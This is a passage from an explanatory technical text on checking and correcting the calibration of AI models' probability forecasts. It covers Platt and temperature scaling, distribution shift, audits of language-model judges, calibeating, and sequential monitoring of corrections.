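In their data, the stretch raised the squared error on pairs of opposite questions, whose probabilities should add up to 100%, by 61%. They also tried changing each set of related forecasts by the smallest amount that made it consistent. This removed every contradiction and cut the Brier score by 2.8%, without using any past outcomes. An overseer with no record of past outcomes can therefore still ask the model the opposite question and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which one to change.

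#### Revisions of the wrong size

When a model updates a forecast on new evidence, the change can be too large or too small even if its forecasts are fairly accurate. Igoe and colleagues compared how far each new experimental result moved a model's log-odds with how far it should have moved them, judging by how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Every model's changes were too large, and those of Qwen3 without reasoning were about eight times too large. The Ibis0 classifier had the best Brier score, but its changes were still more than twice as large as the outcomes justified.

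Random variation between runs exaggerates this result for models that write out their probabilities, but not for the classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds and every change in them by the same slope, so it can't halve the classifier's changes without also shrinking its final forecasts, which needed only a small correction. A manager who reorders stock whenever a forecast drops sharply would need a separate rule for the drops, fitted to past changes in the forecasts.

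#### The tails of numerical forecasts

A model that predicts a quantity may give a range instead of a single number. Suppose it gives a delivery time a 10th percentile of 8 days and a 90th percentile of 20 days. One delivery in ten should fall beyond each end of such a range. In the manager's record, 10% of deliveries were faster than the model's 10th percentile, but only 3% were slower than its 90th. So the model's 90th percentile is too high, but its 10th percentile is fine.

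The manager could turn the range into two yes-or-no forecasts, a 10% chance of less than 8 days and a 10% chance of more than 20. But a map gives every 10% forecast the same corrected value. If it were fitted to equal numbers of both, it would change each to 6.5%, which makes the accurate forecast inaccurate and only half corrects the other. Subtracting a constant number of days from the whole range also fails, because it moves the lower tail as well as the upper one.

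She can correct each percentile separately instead. If the model also gives an 80th percentile, and 10% of past deliveries took longer than that, she can use the model's 80th percentile as her 90th. More extreme percentiles need more data to correct. With 200 deliveries, an accurate 90th percentile would have about 20 deliveries beyond it, so finding only six is strong evidence of an error. An accurate 99th percentile would have about two beyond it, with a 13% chance of none, so her record could not show whether that percentile was too high, even though the slowest deliveries may cost her the most.

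## Applying a correction to cases unlike the record

A correction can fail even when neither the model nor the world has changed, if the new cases differ from those in the record. Suppose all of the purchasing manager's 200 deliveries at 80% came from domestic suppliers, and the company has just started buying overseas. She knows the model was 15 points too confident about domestic deliveries, but she has no outcomes for overseas ones. A *shift* is any such difference between the cases in the record and the cases to which the overseer applies the correction.

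### Changes in the inputs, the base rate and the reliability

An input shift changes the mix of cases but not the chance of the event in any particular case. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that such a shift need not affect calibration. Events forecast at a given probability happen as often as before exactly when the cases with that forecast have the same average true chance in both mixes. If every kind of delivery that the model puts at 80% arrives on time 65% of the time, the manager can still read 80% as 65% however the mix changes.

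A base-rate shift makes the event more or less common overall. In its pure form, cases with each outcome look the same as before. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, give the example of a bank that uses a model to sort customers' messages. One message in ten is a complaint until a service outage, after which four in ten are. The complaints read like earlier complaints, but the model's probabilities are now too low. Bayes' rule gives the right correction:

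new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

The overall odds of a complaint have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. If the model was well calibrated before the outage, a message that it gives a 50% chance of being a complaint now has odds of 6:1, or 86%. The formula adds the same number to the log-odds of every forecast, as the intercept in Platt scaling does. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes that a pure base-rate shift leaves the AUC unchanged. An overseer who finds a clearly different AUC in the new cases can therefore rule out such a shift.

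The same formula shows why it is dangerous to reuse the Platt maps that Igoe and colleagues fitted to biological hypotheses, half of which were true. If an overseer applies the maps where only one hypothesis in ten is true, she has to divide the odds they give by nine, which lowers a corrected forecast of 70% to about 21%.

Finally, a stated probability can start to come true more or less often than before. Only this change necessarily invalidates a map that was right for every kind of case in the record. A change in the base rate alone may leave the map correct. If the company orders more of the deliveries that the model puts at 60%, fewer deliveries arrive on time overall, but each stated probability can still come true as often as before. At the bank, by contrast, the same stated probability came true more often after the outage.

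An overseer can estimate a new base rate without checking any outcomes. A standard procedure is to take the average forecast on the new cases as a first estimate, correct the forecasts with the formula above, average them again, and repeat until the estimate settles. Iqbal and colleagues tried this on simulated base-rate shifts with Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option a user supplies. The procedure lowered the calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, but had no significant effect on three other datasets. Recalibrating on labelled data lowered the error much further. Iqbal and colleagues also found that moderate shifts mattered less than the calibration error the models had before any shift.

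### One map for two domains

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to events in two domains. The events happen 90% of the time in the first domain and 60% in the second. The overseer's record contains equal numbers of these predictions from each domain and doesn't distinguish them, so her map converts 90% to 75%. The table shows how the Brier scores change with the mix.

| Share of cases from the first domain | Raw forecast (90%) | Pooled map (75%) | Separate maps (90% and 60%) |
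|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.330 | 0.2625 | 0.240 |
| 50% | 0.210 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| 75% | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.1275 |
| 90% | 0.114 | 0.1275 | 0.105 |
| 100% | 0.090 | 0.1125 | 0.090 |

With an equal mix, the pooled map improves the score from 0.21 to 0.1875. Whether it helps with other mixes depends on q, the share of cases from the first domain. The raw forecast is accurate in the first domain and 30 points too high in the second, so its excess error is 0.09(1 − q). The pooled map is 15 points off in both domains, so its excess error is always 0.0225. The two errors are equal when q is three quarters, and above that the correction makes the score worse.

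This is another form of the earlier rule about persistent bias. In the record, the gap at 90% is 15 points. When three quarters of the cases come from the first domain, the gap is 7.5 points, so half of the old bias remains. Nothing has changed within either domain, and the pooled map would have looked perfectly calibrated in a test on the overseer's own record.

If she can tell the domains apart, separate maps avoid the problem. They don't help with a third domain from which she has no outcomes.

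### An audit of language-model judges

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well corrections carry over to new domains, using language models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returned a number between 0 and 1, which they treated as the probability that the candidate answer was correct. They determined correctness by fixed rules, such as running unit tests on code.

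The 13 judges were eight small open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, four newer open models with 7 to 9 billion, and one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The eight domains, each with 40 questions, included mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and dialogue summaries. Each transfer used maps fitted for one judge on 24 questions from one domain and tested on 24 questions from another. The other 16 questions from the tested domain provided *target labels*, which are known outcomes for a sample of the new kind of case.

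Each judge covered 56 ordered pairs of domains, giving 448 primary transfers for the eight small judges and 280 transfers for the other five. Repeating the primary transfers with answers from a second model added another 448, for a total of 1,176. The *harm rate* is the share of transfers in which the corrected forecasts had a worse Brier score than the raw ones. The table shows results for the primary transfers and for the repetition.

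| Correction | Change in Brier score | Harm rate | Change, second set of answers | Harm rate, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted in another domain | −0.052 | 0.34 | −0.058 | 0.24 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted in another domain | −0.078 | 0.33 | −0.113 | 0.22 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in another domain | −0.147 | 0.13 | −0.143 | 0.08 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted in all seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 | −0.152 | 0.09 |
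| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 0.12 | −0.102 | 0.11 |
| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.09 | −0.155 | 0.05 |

Platt scaling fitted elsewhere made the forecasts worse in about a third of the primary transfers, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 target labels did so in about a tenth. The two methods differ in both the type of map and the source of the labels, and changing either one alone gives most of the reduction. Temperature scaling fitted elsewhere made the forecasts worse in 13% of transfers, and Platt scaling fitted on target labels did so in 12%. The differences among the three lower rates are well within the margin of error.

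The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, and even the best correction only reached 0.243. Temperature scaling probably did well because it pulls overconfident scores towards 50%, which helps in any domain where the scores contain little information. Platt scaling also carries over the share of correct answers from the domain where it was fitted. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope was almost zero, so the map gave nearly every answer in the new domain the same probability.

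#### Stronger judges

Transferred corrections did worse with better judges. The table shows Brier scores for Platt scaling.

| Judges | Raw | Fitted in another domain | Fitted to 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

For the four larger open models, the transferred Platt map did harm on average, with a harm rate of 0.55. The loss was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the map fitted to its target labels never did harm. The better the raw forecast, the less a correction can improve it and the more a wrong one can damage it. Afrin and Shihab call this trend suggestive because they tested only one frontier model. It is still the result that matters most to an overseer of a capable model, since the large gains in the main table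 came from judges much weaker than any she is likely to use.

#### Why similar accuracy is not enough

The audit gives an overseer little reason to reuse a map just because the event is about as common in the new domain as in the old. The event there was a correct answer, and the gap between the two domains' shares of correct answers had a correlation of only 0.25 with the harm from Platt scaling, with a confidence interval that included zero. In the repetition, the correlation was 0.09.

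Afrin and Shihab also prove that the gap can't be a reliable guide. Suppose a forecaster says 25% half the time and 75% half the time, and both forecasts are accurate in the record. They are still accurate in one new domain, but in a second, events given 25% happen 75% of the time and events given 75% happen 25% of the time. Half of all events happen in the record and in each new domain, so the gap is zero for both new domains. But the uncorrected forecasts have a calibration error of zero in the first new domain and 50 points in the second.

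A formal test based on the gap rejects a map only when the map's error in the new domain must exceed a chosen tolerance. With 16 labels, the margin of error on each average was at least 44 points, and the test rejected no maps. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it rejected only 13% of the maps whose error exceeded the tolerance. The overseer gains far more by using her labels to fit a temperature.

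#### No guaranteed repair without target labels

Suppose every case in a new domain looks the same to the overseer, and the model gives them all the same forecast. In one world the event happens 25% of the time, and in another it happens 75% of the time. Without outcomes from the new domain, she has the same data in both worlds, so any rule must give the same corrected forecast, c, in both. Its errors, |c − 0.25| and |c − 0.75|, add up to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 25 points. No procedure can guarantee a smaller error, however long the record from other domains and however many unlabelled cases she has.

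Leaving the forecast alone has no guarantee either, because the raw forecast is itself one choice of c. Without target labels, the overseer relies on an assumption about the new domain whether or not she corrects the forecast. She can do better than the worst case if she has good reason for her assumption, such as knowing that only the base rate has changed.

#### Better scores and worse decisions

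Afrin and Shihab also tested a decision rule that accepted an answer if the judge's score was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, at a loss of 0.5. A Platt map fitted to the other domains pushed many scores below the cut-off. The share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728, although Platt scaling had improved the average Brier score in the primary transfers. A correction can improve the Brier score by making confident mistakes less extreme, but it also moves the effective cut-off, as with the manager's backup stock. An overseer who decides by a cut-off should therefore test a correction on the loss from the resulting decisions as well as on the Brier score.

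#### Limits of the audit

The 1,176 transfers provide much less evidence than 1,176 independent tests would, because they reuse the same 320 questions and eight domains. Each test had only 24 questions, so chance alone would make some useful maps look harmful. The harm rate also counts a tiny loss the same as a large one.

The prompt called for a grade of how correct an answer was, not the probability that it was correct, so some of the raw error may come from reading the grade as a probability. In two of the domains, the labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, and a small language model settled the borderline cases. The main ranking of methods was still fairly stable. Temperature scaling on target labels was best or tied for best under ten divisions of the questions and under reworded prompts.

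### Reweighting the record

An overseer who lacks target labels may still know how the mix of cases has changed. *Importance weighting* uses this knowledge by giving each case in the record a weight and then fitting the map to the weighted record:

weight = share of such cases among the new cases / share of such cases in the record

In the two-domain example, suppose the new mix is 90% first domain and 10% second. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With these weights, the overseer can correct her map without collecting new outcomes. The weighted frequency at a forecast of 90% is (1.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%) / 2 = 87%, which is the correct frequency in the new mix.

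Afrin and Shihab prove that exact weighting recovers the expected score on the new cases if the chance of the event is unchanged for each kind of case and every kind of new case appears in the record. The overseer must also be able to see what kind of case she has, which is difficult if she receives only a number from a better-informed model.

Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data, because the fit depends mostly on the cases with large weights if there are some. The usual measure of how much data remains is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 100 cases split equally between the two domains, the weights above give 100² / 164, or about 61. Dong and colleagues note that the method becomes unstable when some weights are very large.

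In practice, the overseer has to estimate the weights. Afrin and Shihab trained a classifier to distinguish questions in the record from questions in the new domain, using single words and pairs of words. A past question gets a high weight if, according to the classifier, it could easily have come from the new domain. In a simulation that met both conditions, the estimated weights cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as the true weights did.

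Weighting did not help on the real transfers. Weighted and unweighted Platt scaling both averaged 0.362 in the primary transfers. The classifier could usually separate the two domains perfectly, so the record contained no questions that resembled the new ones. After the researchers capped the largest weights, as is usual, all the weights were nearly equal. The same code had worked in the simulation, so the researchers attribute the failure to the lack of overlap between domains, at least as measured by word counts. A richer description of the questions might reveal some overlap between, for example, mathematics and programming.

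Correcting for an estimated new base rate did even worse. It helped in simulations where only the base rate changed, but on the primary transfers it worsened the average Brier score by 0.023, with a harm rate of 0.49. The real domains evidently differed in more than their base rates, which are all this correction adjusts for.

### Image classifiers under shift

Images allow more controlled tests, because researchers can gradually distort a picture without changing the right answer. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues fitted a temperature to ordinary images and applied it to images with 16 types of distortion at five intensities. The calibration error was low for mild distortions and rose significantly for stronger ones. The correction was still better than none, but other methods, such as averaging the predictions of several separately trained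 networks, tended to do better.

Later models can behave differently. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer classifiers pretrained on very large image collections and found them underconfident on ordinary images. Temperature scaling corrected this well, cutting the calibration error of one model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. As the images became more distorted, the models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, so their uncorrected forecasts became better calibrated. But temperature scaling still raised their confidence, and for the model EVA it increased the calibration error by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest. Every other method they tried also made EVA's calibration worse at these levels. ConvNeXt was also worse calibrated with correction than without it on a set of unusually difficult natural photographs.

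In one study of satellite images, the correction had almost no effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated cloud to the images and tested classifiers built on 16 pretrained models. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and the classifiers became very overconfident. For models pretrained on satellite and aerial images, applying a temperature fitted to clear images left the calibration error under medium cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before. Ignoring the least confident tenth of the predictions also stopped helping as the cloud thickened, because many of the mistakes were confident ones. An overseer could have seen the clouds by looking at the images, but she could not have detected the problem from the forecasts alone.

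#### When an imperfect correction still pays

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers on broad categories, such as orders of plants and animals, and tested them on species or subtypes missing from the training data. In their largest test, a standard network's accuracy fell from 91% on familiar subtypes to 61% on unseen ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. A temperature fitted to familiar subtypes left much of this overconfidence in place but reduced the calibration error on unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%.

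*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a similar result for text. A map fitted to normal text reduced the error on the same text in capital letters 63% as much as a map fitted to the capitalized text did. The table shows calibration errors from both studies.

| New cases | Raw error on familiar cases | Raw error on new cases | Error on new cases with the familiar cases' map | Share of error removed |
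|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen species | 0.103 | 0.193 | 0.083 | 57% |
| Unseen kinds of living things | 0.045 | 0.276 | 0.196 | 29% |
| Unseen kinds of man-made objects | 0.044 | 0.265 | 0.187 | 29% |
| Unseen subtypes in 25 broad categories | 0.025 | 0.217 | 0.178 | 18% |
| Capitalized text, base model | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.169 | 35% |
| Capitalized text, fine-tuned model | 0.056 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 21% |

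Within each study, the map removed a larger share of the error when the forecasts on familiar cases had been further off. A map can only correct errors that show up in the record. If the model was already overconfident there, the map shifts the new forecasts in the right direction, but not far enough. If it was nearly calibrated, as Lehmann and colleagues' classifiers were on clear images, the map changes the new forecasts very little. If it was underconfident, as EVA was, the map can shift them in the wrong direction.

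An overseer should therefore ask whether the new cases are harder than the old ones. A correction for overconfidence probably remains useful on harder cases, but a correction for underconfidence is risky. For example, Michael and colleagues' language models were underconfident on easy questions, and a correction fitted to those questions would have made the models' confidence on hard ones even less accurate.

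Hekler and colleagues' result doesn't hold for all pretrained models. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested classifiers on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or region. For models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration under shift when the fitting data included some unrelated photographs of textures. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones was enough. Methods designed for shift did no better when all methods used the same extra images. The extra images may work by making the map assign lower confidence, which would also explain why they often worsened calibration on familiar cases.

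### Target labels, a simple map or no correction

A few outcomes from the new domain usually help more than a long record from another one. In Su and colleagues' study, a temperature fitted to unseen subtypes closed most of the remaining gap. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, found a similar result for models that classify items in networks, such as papers linked by citations. On five real networks, one temperature chosen using labels from the new domain restored calibration, while estimates made without labels were unreliable.

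An overseer can use target labels to choose between corrections she already has, which takes less data than fitting a new one. Suppose the overseer with the pooled map moves to a third domain and has to decide whether to keep the model's 90% forecasts or correct them to 75%. The better choice is the one closer to the true frequency, so keeping 90% is better if that frequency is above 82.5%. She waits for the outcomes of 16 such forecasts and keeps 90% if at least 14 of the events happened. She chooses correctly 79% of the time if the true frequency is 90%, and 98% of the time if it is 60%.

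By the earlier rule for sampling noise, if events given 80% happen 65% of the time, fitting a new number improves predictions on average after about 10 outcomes, but if they happen 75% of the time, it takes about 75. This is why 16 labels helped badly calibrated judges so much but may not help a model that is only a few points off. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that maps fitted on other datasets occasionally beat maps fitted on the target dataset, which happened when the target's bias was too weak to estimate reliably.

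The labels have to be a fair sample of the new cases. If the purchasing manager hears only about late deliveries, she will conclude that the model is far too optimistic. She may not have to wait for new deliveries, because she can ask the model to predict past deliveries from the same overseas suppliers, provided it has no access to the outcomes.

If she can't get target labels, she should prefer the simplest map. The more flexible method that Su and colleagues tried, which fits separate numbers for each category, did worse than a single temperature on unseen subtypes in three of four datasets. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compared two maps under four conditions within one dataset. Temperature scaling slightly improved the Brier score in all four, but isotonic regression worsened it in three. The judge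 audit is a partial exception, because isotonic regression did slightly better than Platt scaling there, though much worse than temperature scaling.

An overseer is better off leaving the raw forecast alone if the model has been well calibrated in other domains, or if the overseer can't say which way it is likely to err in the new one. But the manager's model was clearly overconfident about domestic deliveries, and overseas deliveries are probably harder to predict, so she has reason to expect some overconfidence there too, though she has no good estimate of how much. Until she has overseas outcomes, she could apply about half of the domestic correction and read 80% as 72% or 73%.

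## Updating a correction and deciding when to drop it

The purchasing manager has so far fitted her map once, to 200 past deliveries. As new outcomes arrive, she has to decide how to update the map and when to stop using it.

### Calibeating

One option is to recompute the table of past frequencies before each new forecast. Foster and Hart call this calibeating because it beats the forecaster's Brier score by the forecaster's calibration error. The first time the forecaster states a number, there is no past frequency, so the overseer can use any number, such as the raw forecast.

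Here are the first five days on which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain:

| Day | Raw forecast | Corrected forecast | Outcome | Squared gap, raw | Squared gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | rain | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 70% | 100% | dry | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 70% | 50% | dry | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70% | 33% | rain | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | dry | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.65** | **2.03** |

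The rule uses the stated number only to sort cases into groups, so it would work just as well if the forecast were "likely" instead of 70%.

Foster and Hart proved that, in the long run, the correction lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's squared calibration error. This holds even if an adversary picks both the forecasts and the weather, as long as the forecaster uses a limited set of numbers.

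The proof compares the rule with the best single replacement for 70% in hindsight, which is the average outcome over all the 70% days. Let yᵢ be the outcome on the i-th such day and aᵢ the average of the outcomes before it. The rule's total squared error is the sum of (yᵢ − aᵢ)². Foster and Hart show that the hindsight average has a total error equal to the sum of (1 − 1/i)(yᵢ − aᵢ)². The difference is

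extra error = Σ (1/i)(yᵢ − aᵢ)² ≤ 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≤ ln n + 1

This total grows so slowly that the extra error per day shrinks towards zero. The proof makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise.

#### What the long run costs

In the five-day example, the corrected forecasts did worse than the raw ones. Suppose that rain falls independently on half of the days given 70%. Replacing 70% with 50% would lower the expected Brier score by 0.2² = 0.04 per day, but the overseer has to learn the 50% from the outcomes. An average of n outcomes has a variance of 0.25/n, which adds to the expected squared error of the next forecast. If she keeps the raw forecast on the first day, her average learning cost over ten days is

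(0.04 + 0.25 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9)) / 10 = 0.075

This is more than the possible gain of 0.04, so the correction does harm. Over 100 days the loss falls to 0.013 per day, so the correction helps.

The rule starts to help on the eighth day, when 0.25/7 falls below 0.04, but it doesn't make up for the early losses until about the 25th day. The overseer can avoid most of these losses by counting the raw forecast as ten earlier outcomes, seven of them rainy. The table shows how far the expected Brier score per day exceeds the lowest achievable score, for a forecaster who needs correcting and for one who doesn't.

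| Forecast used on the 70% days | Rain on 50% of days, over 10 days | Rain on 50%, over 100 days | Rain on 70% of days, over 10 days | Rain on 70%, over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibeating | 0.075 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.011 |
| Calibeating, with the raw forecast counted as ten outcomes | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The overseer incurs extra loss while learning the correction for each number the forecaster uses. With ten numbers in equal use and errors of this size, she would need about 250 cases to break even with the plain rule. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, the total extra loss under any method must grow with the number of different forecasts multiplied by the logarithm of the cases per forecast. This holds for both the Brier score and log loss. If nearly every forecast is a new number,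 the rule has no past outcomes to average. An overseer whose model gives probabilities such as 71.3% should first round them, perhaps to the nearest ten points, or fit one of the maps with only one or two parameters.

#### After a change

The guarantee covers the average over a whole period, not a single case or the days just after a change. Suppose the forecaster improves after 100 days with a 70% forecast, so that rain then falls on 70% of such days. The overseer's corrected forecast starts the second hundred days near 50% and has reached only about 60% by the end. Over those days the correction adds about 0.022 per day to the Brier score, while the raw forecasts need no correction. Over all 200 days, the corrected forecasts still score slightly better, at 0.018 above the minimum compared with 0.020 for the raw ones. The guarantee holds, but the overseer would have done better to drop the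 correction after the first hundred days.

Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, tested calibeating on 200,000 successive forecasts from a neural network that tells cats from dogs. Halfway through, they began flipping each label with 20% probability, which made the network overconfident. Calibeating cut the calibration error over the whole stream from 0.154 to 0.058. Applying a further procedure to the calibeaten forecasts cut it to 0.013, which illustrates Foster and Hart's warning that calibeating's own output may need correcting. But Hu and colleagues report only averages over the whole stream, which don't show how well the correction worked just after the change. They also showed the network the same 2,000 pictures 100 times each, so every forecast recurred far more often than an overseer could expect.

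Discarding old outcomes makes the map adapt faster but also makes it noisier, which is why rolling windows generally did not fix the corrections to economic forecasts.

### Three tests over time

#### Advertising clicks

The best recent evidence on how much history to use comes from online advertising. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) trained three models to predict clicks on mobile adverts and corrected each day's forecasts with Platt or isotonic maps fitted to data from the preceding hours. With six hours of data, correction cut calibration error by up to 61% where the error had been large, but increased it in 16 of 48 applications.

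Sampling noise can't explain much of this harm, because each fit used at least 620,000 adverts. In the worst case, a model predicted clicks about 0.7 percentage points too low during the evening and then about 0.3 points too high the next day. The Platt map therefore raised forecasts that were already too high, and the calibration error rose from 0.005 to 0.011.

On days that allowed a fair comparison, 13 to 17 of 36 applications were harmful when the maps were fitted to six hours of data. With 12 hours, only three to five were harmful, but with 24 hours the number rose to between nine and 11. A sample the size of one hour's data but spread over the full 12 hours achieved 88% of the improvement. For an overseer, 200 deliveries from one busy week may therefore be less useful than 50 spread over a year.

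Liu also looked for a way to predict when a correction would do harm. Liu tested the model's calibration error in the hours used for fitting, on the theory that a model needs correcting only when it has recently been inaccurate. A cut-off chosen on the first set of models did not help on a second set trained a day later. All of these results come from ten days in 2014, and the errors were small to begin with, so the corrections raised or lowered profits in a simulated auction by less than 0.3%.

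#### Open cases

*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes a system that uses documents arriving over time to predict whether and when open cases will end in success or failure. Wu fitted an isotonic map to an earlier period and applied it to a later one. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), a measure of ranking suited to rare events, fell by 0.009.

Wu attributes the result to a change in the base rate. But if Wu applied the map directly to the ranked probabilities, the map could have harmed the ranking only by creating ties. The test also doesn't show whether the probabilities themselves improved. They needed improvement, because in one band the system predicted about 2% and the event happened 9% of the time. Wu cautions that the result covers one method and one way of fitting it. Wu did not try a map fitted to the period just before the test.

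#### Weekly stock-market forecasts

Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, compared three corrections on a question with few outcomes. They used Jev, the commercial decision model that Iqbal and colleagues tested. Every Friday they gave it the week's headlines and asked whether the Nasdaq-100 share index would close lower four weeks later. From January 2025 to September 2026, the average probability Jev gave to a lower close was 48%, but the index closed lower about 38% of the time.

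Platt scaling and isotonic regression learned from the outcomes of Jev's earlier forecasts. The third correction, a base-rate adjustment, used none of those outcomes. It moved Jev's average to the historical frequency of falls since 1990:

corrected log-odds = raw log-odds − average log-odds of Jev's forecasts so far + log-odds of the historical frequency

With an average forecast of 48% and a historical frequency of 36.5%, a forecast of 52% becomes 40%.

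| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, raw | 0.247 | 0.101 |
| Jev, with the base-rate adjustment | 0.236 | 0.015 |
| Historical frequency every week | 0.235 | 0.010 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression made the forecasts worse. Both methods needed 26 known outcomes before they could start, so Zając and Dyrek scored them only from July 2025. The recalibrated forecasts had Brier scores of 0.246 to 0.280, depending on the method and the information Jev received, compared with 0.234 to 0.239 for the historical frequency over the same weeks.

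The small number of outcomes is enough to explain this. Successive four-week periods overlap, so 88 weekly forecasts provide only about 22 independent outcomes. Removing a 10-point bias improves the score by 0.01. By the earlier rule for sampling noise, fitting two numbers worsens it by about 0.02 with 22 independent outcomes, and by 0.07 with the six or seven that 26 weekly forecasts provide. Platt scaling would have needed nearly four years of forecasts for the improvement to offset the sampling noise.

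The base-rate adjustment succeeded partly because the frequency of falls stayed close to its historical level. In a long bear market, it would have moved the forecasts in the wrong direction. Jev's forecasts varied only between 45% and 54% and did not distinguish good weeks from bad ones, so an overseer could have done equally well by ignoring the model and using the historical frequency. The adjustment would still have changed an investor's decisions. Under a standard betting formula, an investor using the raw forecasts would have kept 1% of the money in shares and earned 3.1% a year, while one using the adjusted forecasts would have kept 98% in shares and earned 14.5%.

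### Scoring both forecasts side by side

The overseer should store every raw forecast next to its corrected version, with the date and the version of the model. If she stores only the corrected forecasts, she can't tell whether the correction is helping, and she may fit her next map to forecasts she has already corrected. Wu's system similarly keeps raw scores and the model version so that its users can move a cut-off later without rebuilding anything.

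As outcomes arrive, she scores the raw and corrected forecasts by log loss and keeps a running total of the corrected forecasts' loss minus the raw forecasts' loss. When the model gives a delivery an 80% chance of arriving on time and she corrects that to 65%, an on-time arrival adds ln(0.80/0.65) = 0.21 to the total and a late one subtracts ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.56. She drops the correction if the total reaches 3.0, because the outcomes are then 20 times as probable under the raw forecasts as under the corrected ones (ln 20 = 3.0). If 48 of the next 60 such deliveries arrive on time, the total is 48 × 0.21 − 12 × 0.56, or about 3.3, so she drops the correction.

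She has to choose the limit before she sees the results. An ordinary significance test allows for one look at the data, and someone who repeats it after every delivery will eventually get a significant result by chance. But if the corrected probabilities are right, the chance that the running total ever reaches 3.0 is at most one in 20, however often she checks. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) develops this kind of test for comparing two forecasters, and gives confidence intervals for the difference in their scores, which remain valid under continuous monitoring.

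If the model's 80% forecasts have become accurate, the total takes about 55 deliveries on average to reach 3.0. It would reach a limit of 1.6 in about 30, but that limit would allow up to a one in five chance of dropping a good correction. The stricter limit is not obviously better, because in this example keeping a useless correction does as much harm per delivery as dropping a useful one. An overseer who has reason to suspect a change should therefore choose a lower limit.

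If the overseer keeps a total from the first day, a correction that gained 10 points in its first year would have to lose 13 before she noticed that it had stopped working. She can instead count from the point at which the correction was furthest ahead. With a limit of 3.0, this gives a false alarm roughly once in a few hundred deliveries. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes control charts that test incoming outcomes for signs that events have become more common or rarer than forecast, or that forecasts have become too extreme or too cautious. She could run such charts on her corrected forecasts and use their signals to help decide what to change in the next map.

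All of these calculations assume independent outcomes, so 30 deliveries on one delayed ship would again count as roughly one.

### A new model version is a new forecaster

The overseer should start a new record whenever the developer replaces the model or she changes its prompt or tools. Even small changes can matter. When Liu trained the same simple model on two five-day periods that started a day apart, one version's calibration error was 20% to 27% higher than the other's on the same test days. Larger changes can make a correction mostly unnecessary, as the training by Igoe and colleagues did for Qwen3. Yuan and colleagues found that the fixed stretch that improved one system's forecasts in 2025 worsened another's in 2026.

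So when the version changes, she should go back to the raw forecasts by default. She can keep calculating the old correction without acting on it, and start using it again if it outperforms the raw forecasts by the limit she set.

To build the new record quickly, she can again use predictions of past cases, as long as the new version was not trained on the outcomes and cannot look them up. Zając and Dyrek checked whether Jev had been trained on past market outcomes by giving it pairs of statements about market events, one true and one false. For events in 2022, Jev gave the true statements a probability averaging 88 percentage points higher than the false ones. The gap shrank to between 21 and 45 points for events in late 2024 and disappeared for those in early 2025, so they could not use earlier weeks to fit a correction. A company's private delivery records are less likely to have been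 in a model's training data, but a model with access to the company's files could look them up.

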